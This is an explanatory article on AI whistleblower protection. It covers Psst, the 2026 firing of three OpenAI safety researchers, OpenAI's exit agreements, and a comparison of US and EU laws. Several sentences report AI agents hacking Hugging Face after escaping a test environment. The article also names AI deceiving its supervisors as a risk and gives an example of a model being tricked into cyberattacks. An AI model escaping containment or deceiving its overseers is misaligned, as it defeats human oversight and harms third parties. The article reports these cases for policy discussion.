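Several AI safety researchers publicly quit their jobs in autumn 2026, but no known account gives Psst a role in any of the departures. In September the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech reported in *Out of control* that another AI researcher had quit and warned of an existential risk to humanity. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, then resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that companies should run AI labs like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

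Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) and told reporters that they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

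Much of the dispute is about contact with outside safety organisations. In July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, in the investigation of the incident. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. All three say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required.

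The closest link to Psst is an opinion article in Fortune, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), which Scorah wrote with Alex Turner and Karl Koch. They argued that the dismissals showed the danger of relying on AI companies to regulate themselves. Scorah's co-authorship does not show that Psst advised any of the three researchers, and she also works at Back Channel.

Psst could have offered Korbak, Wang and Balesni a lawyer, but they did not need its help to find one another. They had started a position paper together before they joined OpenAI, and after losing their jobs they wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, under their own names.

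The Safe might be more useful to the people who stayed. Korbak and colleagues wrote in the letter that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

OpenAI's staff can still organise around a broad cause. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But a petition is little help to someone who knows a single confidential fact about a model and cannot ask colleagues about it without giving themselves away.

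## What do the founders say about AI risk, secrecy agreements and the law?

Gibson told Jones that if nobody regulates the AI industry, "we're going to need insiders to tell us what's going on". She thinks tighter secrecy since Haugen's leak has made this harder for insiders. She also thinks the public asks too much of them, and told GIJN that "raising red flags should not have to be a heroic act". She told TIME that during her decade at Reprieve, civil society groups used whistleblowers' information but failed to protect the whistleblowers, many of whom went to jail.

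Insiders cannot fully replace a regulator, which can demand documents and fine a company. Insiders can report only what they happen to see, and somebody else has to act on it.

In their opinion articles, Scorah and Petras criticise self-regulation by AI companies and call for workers and watchdogs to have a say. The detailed legal argument comes mainly from a June 2025 policy brief that Gibson and Brown, Psst's staff attorney, wrote with three authors from other groups.

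### The gap in American law

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, a brief by Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), names two kinds of risk. People could use AI to design biological weapons or to attack hospitals and reservoirs. AI could also go wrong without a malicious user, for instance by deceiving the people who supervise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), cites a later failure of the second kind, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems.

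American law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while much dangerous AI development is legal. Aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining have their own federal whistleblower laws, but AI does not. The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts cover financial wrongdoing. Forty-four states limit an employer's power to fire someone for a disclosure in the public interest, but courts have required the worker to identify a specific law the employer broke.

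A worker can try to turn a safety concern into a securities complaint by arguing that a lab misled investors when it broke its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument fails if the lab never made such commitments.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) give an example of this gap in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A lab learns from safety tests that a user can trick its new model into carrying out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The lab adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, then releases the model. In the original example, the lab also misrepresents the test results. Suppose instead that it publishes nothing about them, which makes the release easier to defend as lawful. An employee reports the danger to a federal agency, and the lab fires the employee.

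In June 2025 this employee would have had little protection in California. Sarbanes-Oxley covers only fraud and breaches of securities rules, and the state's general whistleblower law requires a suspected breach of the law. New York's law also covers serious and specific dangers to public health or safety, so the same employee might have had a case there.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can discourage workers from speaking out even when the law is on their side. OpenAI's exit agreements became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign one. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017. People who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. People who signed could never criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, so outsiders didn't know about the terms.

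Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and confirmed on 11 May, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, that he had not signed OpenAI's exit agreement. Vox published the terms six days later. OpenAI contacted him within three hours, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Altman said he had not known about the provisions for taking equity back, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them. OpenAI promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from it, unless the clause bound both sides. More than 500 people may have signed the agreement.

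Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism and to set up anonymous reporting channels. Wilson and colleagues credit this letter with ending OpenAI's agreements, but according to AIWI's timeline, the company had already backed down in May, after one named person and a reporter exposed the terms.

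In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company had required employees to give up federal whistleblower rewards and to get its consent before sharing confidential information with federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies from stopping people who want to report possible securities violations. Whether the SEC took any action is not public.

Other labs remained free to propose similar terms after OpenAI's retreat. Bullock and Arnold think a court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can silence someone who would eventually win. In an anonymous survey quoted in the brief, one AI employee believed that using a government channel would have breached their confidentiality agreements.

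### The aviation comparison

Wilson and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where a law called AIR21 protects workers who report safety problems to their employer or the federal government. A worker who suffers retaliation has 90 days to complain to OSHA, the agency that dismissed Baig's complaint. The Federal Aviation Administration investigates the safety problem itself. According to the brief, workers can also refuse tasks that they reasonably believe would break aviation rules.

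OSHA took nearly four years to investigate the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, and another three years passed before he gave a deposition. He died by suicide on the third day of the deposition. The brief concludes that whistleblowers need a way out of slow agency proceedings. Ten more employees came forward after the death of another Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean. Wilson and colleagues argue that Boeing would have found it harder to dismiss these workers one by one if they had known of each other earlier. Psst makes the same argument for the Safe.

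The comparison is limited because aviation has a specialist regulator and detailed safety rules. A mechanic can often name the rule a company broke, and an agency can enforce it. An AI whistleblower law would protect the person who reports a danger, but it would not by itself give any agency the power to stop a lawful release.

### Which laws meet the brief's seven requirements?

The brief ends with seven requirements for a good law and urges Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. Neither that bill nor SB 53, an AI safety law that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, meets all seven. This table compares the Senate bill as introduced with SB 53 as the California Legislature passed it.

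| Requirement | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employers may not stop workers from reporting lawbreaking, serious public risks or broken public commitments | Partly: covers breaches of federal law and "substantial and specific" dangers, but not broken commitments as such | Partly: covers catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53, which can include a large lab breaking its own safety framework |
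| 2. No retaliation, a right to refuse dangerous work, and the burden of proof on the employer | Mostly: no right to refuse | Mostly: no new right to refuse |
| 3. Protection for contractors, unpaid advisers, board members, interns and people who help whistleblowers | Partly: current and former employees and independent contractors | No: only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents |
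| 4. No enforcement of gagging contracts or forced arbitration | Yes | Partly: bans gagging contracts but does not mention arbitration |
| 5. Freedom to give trade secrets to oversight bodies | No specific provision | Partly: contracts may not block protected reports, and the reports are exempt from public records requests |
| 6. Access to federal court if the Labor Department takes more than 180 days | Yes, with a jury | Different route: a lawsuit under state law, with temporary court orders available |
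| 7. A duty to tell workers their rights | No | Yes |

The third requirement would protect people who connect a whistleblower with legal or technical support. Psst's staff do this, so the organisation has a direct interest in this requirement.

Grassley's bill would probably protect the employee in the cyberattack example, if a court agreed that the danger was substantial and specific and that the lab had not responded appropriately. SB 53 might not protect them. The employee would need a job that involves managing serious safety risks, and reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Damage of tens of millions of dollars would fall far short, so the case would depend on how many people the attack might hurt. SB 53 also counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight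 or escapes control, which might exclude an attack that a criminal directed step by step. If the lab had also lied about its test results, as in Bullock and Arnold's original version, the employee could report the false statement as a breach of SB 53.

California lawmakers narrowed the protections before passing the bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, one change removed contractors, even though they often test and audit AI systems. Winshell criticised these late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Luskin was also critical in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), but praised the protection for internal reports and the duty to post workers' rights.

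Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects disclosures to journalists, so the former Microsoft employees Psst represented would have gained little from either. A deposit in the Safe would also not count as a protected report, although legal privilege may keep it confidential. In their brief, Psst's lawyers propose the same limit, which would leave one of the main routes Psst offers its clients unprotected.

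Grassley's bill has made little progress. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it to express support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, still showed the bill in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the best chance of a vote. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill by mid-October. It is unclear whether the final version will include the amendment, and Congress does not appear to have enacted it by early December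 2026.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so its whistleblower rules could be at risk, depending on the bill's final wording.

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has protected whistleblowers by applying the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive meets more of the brief's list than SB 53 does. It covers contractors, trainees, volunteers and people who help whistleblowers, puts the burden of proof on the employer, and does not let workers sign away their rights. It also allows workers to reveal trade secrets when necessary to expose a breach, and requires larger employers to explain how to report. In some circumstances it protects disclosures to the press, which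 is not on the brief's list. It has no equivalent of the 180-day rule, because national courts and authorities handle retaliation claims.

The directive still covers only reports about breaches of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the release in the example could be illegal in Europe. It is less clear how much this would help an employee in San Francisco.

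### The trade-secret objection

The Information reported that several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against legislation that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that it could put their trade secrets at risk. Anthropic did support SB 53, however. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since a very broad law could let a disgruntled employee give a lab's methods to a competitor and claim to be a whistleblower.

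Wilson and colleagues reply that workers can often report a danger without revealing a secret. For example, the way a lab tests its models may be secret, while its finding that a model is dangerous might not be. A worker who needs secret material as evidence can give it to officials in confidence. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers if they concern a suspected breach of the law. Wilson and colleagues also say that few whistleblowers have harmed a company by revealing trade secrets. Their main example is Theranos, where three employees exposed blood tests that did not work.

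This deals well with the risk of leaks to competitors, but workers who report dangers that break no law still have a legal problem. Someone who gives the government secret technical details about a dangerous but legal model may fall outside the exemption in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, because they are not reporting a breach of the law. Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore not protected. Wilson and colleagues asked Congress to extend the trade-secret exemption to serious public risks, but the bill as introduced does not.

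Theranos is also an awkward example because one of its whistleblowers, Tyler Shultz, spoke to The Wall Street Journal, and the brief's proposal would not protect a disclosure to a newspaper. The small number of known leaks is weak evidence too, because existing contracts and lawsuits may be keeping it small.

### Reporting inside the company

Strong internal channels would avoid some of these disputes, because the information would never leave the company. Jones raised this as a counterpoint to Psst's approach, and the brief also says that internal reporting can fix a problem early and spare the company a scandal. Psst is more cautious with its own clients. When GIJN tested the Safe, it found advice to consider avoiding human resources hotlines. The two positions are compatible if the brief describes how a good channel should work and Psst's advice reflects doubts about existing ones.

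OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and says employees may report to agencies such as the SEC. OpenAI also has a hotline for anonymous reports. Among other weaknesses in the policy, AIWI found that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding and that it is unclear how independent the investigators are of the company's lawyers and executives.

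In January 2026 OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. Anthropic had shared details and promised to publish the rest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored companies on their secrecy agreements. It gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta and xAI scored 0. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

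SB 53 requires part of this. Large AI developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on each investigation, and must generally share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. These duties could make it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint, but the company still investigates itself.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose a government office to receive and investigate tips about AI companies. Some of their ten recommendations resemble the brief's requirements or Psst's services. These include a ban on retaliation, anonymous reporting through a lawyer or website, and advice for people unsure whether to report. They also suggest witness protection for people who face threats of violence.

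Beri and Baker's biggest addition to the brief's seven requirements is financial rewards for whistleblowers. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. Because AI workers may be giving up very large salaries, Beri and Baker suggest paying them a higher share unless the penalties are large enough.

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. Employers retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers. Half reported internally first, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, although only four people used a process that could have paid them. These figures probably understate how often internal reporting works, because whistleblowers rarely become well known when their company fixes the problem quietly. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample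 is small and contains only successful disclosures.

A reward scheme would also need enough staff to find the useful tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid rewards to 47 people.

Rewards would not help the employee in the cyberattack example, because there is no fine to share when a release is lawful. Even when a lab breaks the law, rewards might be too small. SB 53 has no reward scheme and caps fines at $1 million per violation. If California paid whistleblowers 30% of the maximum fine, a worker would receive $300,000, less than a fifth of the equity that Kokotajlo risked.
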